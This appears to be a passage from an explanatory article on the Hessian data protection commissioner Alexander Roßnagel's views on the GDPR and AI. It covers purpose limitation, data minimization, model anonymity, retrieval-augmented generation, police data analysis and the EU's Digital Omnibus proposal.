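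Two years later, in *Datenschutz-Grundverordnung* (2018), he still did not expect the GDPR to bring uniform or modern rules, but he had some hope of better enforcement. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Roßnagel and Geminn's *Evaluation der Datenschutz-Grundverordnung aus Verbrauchersicht* (2019), an opinion for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, lists penalties and data protection by design among the improvements for consumers. By July 2020 they called the GDPR a great achievement but only a first attempt.

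They were much less pleased with the European Commission, complaining that its June 2020 evaluation of the GDPR did not discuss a single proposal for improving the regulation. Most of their own 33 amendments are small changes of wording, which makes them easier to adopt than the 2016 program. None of them covers the problem of anonymous statistics, which the 2020 book discusses in a separate chapter on the longer-term development of the law.

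## What does his position mean for training and using AI systems?

Roßnagel thinks AI systems cannot fully comply with the GDPR as it stands, and he wants lawmakers to pass special rules that permit training and use under certain conditions. He argues this in HBDI's *Vierundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Achter Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit* (2025), his annual report to the Hessian parliament, signed in February 2026. He writes that the GDPR has no specific rules on personal data in AI systems and that some of its principles, such as data minimization, contradict the way these systems work. Developers also have no practical way to honor the rights to correction and erasure in large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

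He also sees a gap in the legal grounds for training that mainly affects public authorities. A company may be able to train on personal data by relying on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against those of the people concerned. Authorities may not use this ground when carrying out their official tasks. Roßnagel therefore wants a Hessian statute that expressly allows them to train and use AI. They would have to anonymize or pseudonymize the data first, and could use personal data only if training would otherwise be ineffective or take disproportionate effort. In that case, they could use any lawfully collected data, including data collected for a different purpose.

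This fits the 2016 proposal to let the legislature grant a single application a broad purpose in return for safeguards, though it may sound odd from a defender of purpose limitation. The weak point is the test of disproportionate effort, because the authority that wants the data would apply it. Roßnagel had criticized the GDPR for similarly letting companies judge their own changes of purpose.

A bill by the Greens in the Hessian parliament prompted these remarks. The responsible committee rejected it, but Roßnagel still recommends a law. Hamburg has had a legal provision permitting AI in public administration since November 2024, and in September 2025 the government of Baden-Württemberg approved a draft law that also covers training.

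### His own views and the authorities' joint positions

Roßnagel gives his own views in the annual report. Most German guidance on AI comes from the conference of the federal and state data protection authorities (DSK), where he is one of many members. The DSK issued its first major statement on AI, the Hambach Declaration, in April 2019, before he took office. It published its guidance for organizations that choose and use AI systems on 6 May 2024, in the year he chaired the conference, but that guidance is a joint text of the authorities.

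His staff take an active part in the permanent working group on AI that the DSK founded at the end of 2024. In June 2025 the DSK published recommendations on technical and organizational measures for AI systems, arranged by life-cycle stage from design to operation. In October it added guidance, to which his office contributed, on systems that look up documents before they answer.

Roßnagel has also investigated individual companies. His office sent OpenAI questions about ChatGPT in 2023 and now takes part in a joint German examination of the company. In February 2025 he and six other state commissioners opened a case against the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek, mainly because it sends users' inputs and files to servers in China. In May they told DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German app stores, stop the transfers or meet the legal conditions for them. HBDI reports that DeepSeek did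 none of these, though it appointed a representative in the EU. The Berlin commissioner then reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The case concerns data transfers much more than training, so it reveals little about how Roßnagel would apply purpose limitation to a model.

### Collecting training data

Developers of large language models take most of their training text from the internet. In *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), who work for the federal data protection commissioner, give the example of Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They say it is very hard to remove all personal data from collections of that size, so in case of doubt one has to assume that some remain.

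People posted these texts for their own reasons, and the developer now wants to use them for a different purpose. Where both purposes are clear, Roßnagel has enforced purpose limitation without much difficulty. A company that had run coronavirus test centers sent more than 1.3 million advertising emails to people who had been tested there. It had collected their data to carry out and bill for the tests, report the results and keep the required records. He held that advertising was incompatible with these purposes, banned it where people had not consented, and opened proceedings that could lead to a fine.

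Specifying a purpose is harder for a general-purpose model, because its developer does not know what customers will do with it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed a closely related question in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A developer that relies on legitimate interests must state its interest clearly and precisely, and that interest must be real, not speculative. The EDPB gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example of an interest that may qualify.

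That example is fairly generous, since users may ask such an agent about almost anything. The French authority, CNIL, is slightly stricter. It accepts the development of a general-purpose model as a purpose if the developer names the type of model and its foreseeable capabilities. A developer could therefore state the purpose as "developing a large language model that can answer questions and summarize text", but not just as "developing AI".

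Defining the purpose by what the model can do is probably the best option under current law, but it leaves out what anyone will use the model for. The Constitutional Court required a clear and precise purpose in 1983 so that people could foresee how their data would be used. People who know that a model can summarize text still can't tell whether an employer will use it to summarize their job applications. By the reasoning of the 2016 study, a purpose this broad would need a decision by the legislature. This is an inference from that earlier work, and Roßnagel's proposal for a statute on training covers only public authorities.

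Transparency is difficult because developers usually have no contact with the people whose texts they copy. The EDPB deals with this partly by asking what people could reasonably expect. It says authorities should consider whether the data were public, what privacy settings the website offered and whether people know that their data are online. This gives more protection to someone whose private photograph a stranger has posted than to someone who runs a public blog. But it relies on an estimate of what people would have expected instead of informing them.

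### Training the model

Collecting data and training on them are legally separate steps, and the data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg (LfDI) discusses them separately in *Rechtsgrundlagen im Datenschutz beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024). For training, the main question is how much personal data the developer needs.

The EDPB wants the authorities to check whether the developer could reach its goal in a less intrusive way and whether the amount of personal data is proportionate. It therefore assumes that data minimization can work for AI, whereas Roßnagel lists the principle among the rules that conflict with it. The EDPB seems closer to the truth, since a developer can leave out websites full of personal details, remove names and account numbers, or use a smaller data set. Roßnagel himself says in the same annual report that using a smaller model trained on less data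 counts as data minimization.

His point is stronger if he means that the principle sets no clear upper limit. More text often makes a better model, so a developer whose purpose is the best possible model can call nearly all text necessary. He and his co-authors had described this problem for big data, where the necessity test weakens as the purpose becomes vaguer.

Roßnagel and his colleagues once proposed lighter duties for processing without targeted personal reference, provided the data are deleted immediately. The proposal might help developers of language models, who usually want a model to learn German and do not care whether a sentence is about Ms. Müller or Mr. Schmidt. But a developer that keeps its data set for the next model would fail the deletion requirement, and so would one whose model has memorized parts of the text. They designed the category for things like radio tag readers,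 so applying it to language models is again an inference.

### Releasing the model

If a finished model is anonymous, data protection law stops applying to it, and the developer can sell it for any purpose. The EDPB does not accept that models trained on personal data are always anonymous, and it requires the authorities to decide case by case. The developer has to show an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set and that ordinary queries could produce such data, even by accident. The test takes into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

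It will often be hard to show that a large language model is anonymous. In a submission to a consultation on such models, Pesch (2025), who teaches data protection and AI law at Erlangen, pointed out that researchers had extracted training data, including personal data, from all the relevant pretrained models. She added that generative models reveal far more of their training data than other kinds of machine learning models. Successful extraction makes a blanket claim of anonymity hard to defend, although it doesn't show how likely someone is to find a particular person's data.

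A judgment by the EU's Court of Justice on 4 September 2025 made it easier to treat *training data* as anonymous. After the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular, the EU body that winds up failing banks collected submissions from creditors, replaced their names with random codes and passed the documents to the auditors Deloitte, who could not tell who had written them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, with the EDPB's support, argued that the data were still personal because somebody could link them to the creditors. The court held that this is not always enough. As HBDI explains the ruling, it depends on whether the organization holding the data can identify the people with the means available to it, so the same data can be anonymous for one organization and personal for another.

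Roßnagel welcomes this and expects it to make AI development much easier. On his reading, a hospital could replace patients' names with codes and pass the records to an AI company, and the company could train on them outside the GDPR as long as it could not identify anyone. The hospital would still have to tell patients who might receive their data. His reading of the case law is plausible, but the ruling also widens the anonymity gap that worried him in 2016. The ruling may not help much with a chatbot released to the public, since some users will have the knowledge to recognize the people it describes.

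The EDPB holds that if a developer unlawfully trained a model on personal data but then made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier breach should not affect its later use. The authorities can still punish the breach. If the model still contains personal data, another company that wants to use it must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The check must be more thorough for riskier uses, and any finding against the developer by a court or authority is especially relevant.

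Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, want to close this gap with a separate idea they call purpose limitation for models. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), they propose that anyone who trains a model should have to define its purpose, and that nobody should be allowed to use it for another. The rule would apply even if all the training data were anonymous. They worry that someone could use a model trained for a good purpose such as medical research, or the anonymized data behind it, to price insurance or screen job applicants.

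Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal goes further than Roßnagel's and sets the limit at a more practical point. He would ban certain statistical questions, while their rule would let the researchers build their model and only keep the insurer from using it. The rule would not stop an interviewer who has only read a statistic in the newspaper. It is also hard to see how it would work for a general-purpose model. If "answering questions" is an acceptable purpose, the rule excludes almost nothing, and if it is not, nobody may build such a model.

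### Using it on a person

When someone uses a system on a particular person, the purpose is usually much clearer. An office that wants help with housing benefit applications can say what data it needs and from whom, and it can tell the applicants. The remaining problems are mostly with the underlying model, because it is hard to look up, correct or delete one person's data in a neural network.

The DSK's October 2025 guidance covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), one way to reduce this problem. When a user asks a question, a search function finds passages with a similar meaning in a separate collection of documents and adds them to the question. The language model then writes its answer mainly from these passages. Because the facts come from the documents, a smaller model can be good enough, and smaller models tend to memorize less of their training data. If a person asks for a correction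 or deletion, the office can edit the documents without changing the model.

HBDI is enthusiastic about RAG, partly because it would let German authorities rely less on American and Chinese companies. The office used a RAG system to help write its chapter on the subject. But Roßnagel does not claim that RAG makes an unlawfully trained model lawful. That question remains open, and he expects users to need further safeguards such as filters.

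He would give people a right to have a human review decisions made using AI. His proposed statute would allow authorities to automate decisions in which the law leaves them no discretion. It might also include the *KI-Rüge* (AI objection), a remedy that already exists in Schleswig-Holstein. Anyone who receives a decision based on an AI system could demand within a month that a human check it and confirm, change or cancel it. This remedy is easy to understand and takes little effort to use, but it applies only after the decision has been made and helps only people who know that an AI system was involved.

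Roßnagel would make exceptions for some uses by the police and the domestic intelligence service, where the stakes are higher. The Federal Constitutional Court had ruled on one such use on 16 February 2023, in a case about laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed the police to link and analyze their stored data automatically. Hesse was already doing this with software from the American company Palantir.

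The judges started with purpose limitation. Police may generally use data for a new purpose only if that purpose is important enough to have justified collecting the data by similarly intrusive means. Data from a bugged apartment therefore face much stricter limits than data from a traffic accident report. The judges held that linking data with software also needs its own justification, because the analysis may reveal things that no single file contained and is therefore a separate interference with people's rights. How strong the justification must be depends on the kinds and amount of data and on the method, and the judges considered self-learning systems especially risky.

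The court found both laws unconstitutional because they allowed analysis well before there was a specific danger and set hardly any limits on the data or methods. It struck down Hamburg's provision but let Hesse keep using its provision, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest. In September 2025, the DSK was still calling on lawmakers to bring police data analysis into line with the constitution.

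The judgment supports Roßnagel's general approach, since the court kept purpose limitation and demanded further rules graded by risk. But it concerns the state, and does not require a statute before a company combines its customer records and runs a model on them.

### The plan to change the GDPR

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A new Article 88c would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent or the interests of the people concerned outweigh those of the company. Companies would have to minimize data when they choose sources and train the AI, guard against the disclosure of data that remain in the model, and inform people better. People would also get an unconditional right to object.

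Under another proposed change, developers would have to try to avoid collecting sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could leave the data in place but would have to prevent the system from using them in its answers or disclosing them. The Commission would also state in the definition of personal data that information is not personal for an organization that cannot identify anyone with the means reasonably likely to be available to it.

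Business groups want to go further. DIHK, the umbrella organization of Germany's chambers of commerce, calls the package a step in the right direction but says the GDPR would remain unsuitable for small and medium-sized firms and partly hostile to innovation. It asks for "safe harbor" rules that would give law-abiding companies certainty. A study published by IHK München, the Munich chamber, describes the risk-based approach as a structural principle of the GDPR, which is nearly the opposite of Roßnagel's criticism that the regulation is risk-neutral. According to the study, this approach is the key to reconciling data protection with innovation, including in the legal grounds for AI training.

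There is a good argument for wider use of data in training. A person whose blog post is one of billions of texts loses very little if a model learns grammar from it. Most of the harm comes later, when the model reveals something about her or somebody uses it to make a decision about her, and the law could concentrate on those moments. The argument depends on developers preventing models from reproducing memorized data, which they have not yet done reliably. It also does not address Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's concern about harm to people whose data were never in the training set.

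Germany's consumer federation, Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, warns in *Digitaler Omnibus* that the package undermines transparency, purpose limitation and accountability. In a DSK press release (2026), the body's chair for that year, Tobias Keber, welcomed the aim of coordinating Europe's many digital laws but argued that changing central definitions does not create legal certainty. The German authorities want new rules on AI, with more safeguards and clearer legal grounds than the Commission offers, according to MLex's *Tighter rules for AI are needed in EU’s Digital Omnibus*. In December 2025 they also called for making manufacturers responsible, as Roßnagel has done since 2001.

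Roßnagel comments only briefly on the proposal in the annual report. He cites it as further evidence that AI needs specific rules, and notes that Article 88c would apply only to private bodies, so Hesse would still need its own law for the administration. The article only partly fits his earlier work. It is a rule for a particular technology, which he had long called for, but it would apply equally to a spam filter and to a system that builds personality profiles. Little may change for companies in practice, since the EDPB already lets them rely on legitimate interests. At least for individuals who know that a developer has their data, the unconditional right to object would be a real improvement, because a company can override the present right if it has compelling reasons.

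The member states gave their final approval in June 2026 to the part of the package that amends the EU's AI Act, but the GDPR part has moved more slowly. In *Reformimpulse für den EU-Regulierungsrahmen*, Paal (2026) listed it as still under negotiation on 14 July 2026, with the final talks between Parliament, member states and Commission due in the first quarter of 2027. On that timetable, developers and authorities will have to work with the existing GDPR at least until then.
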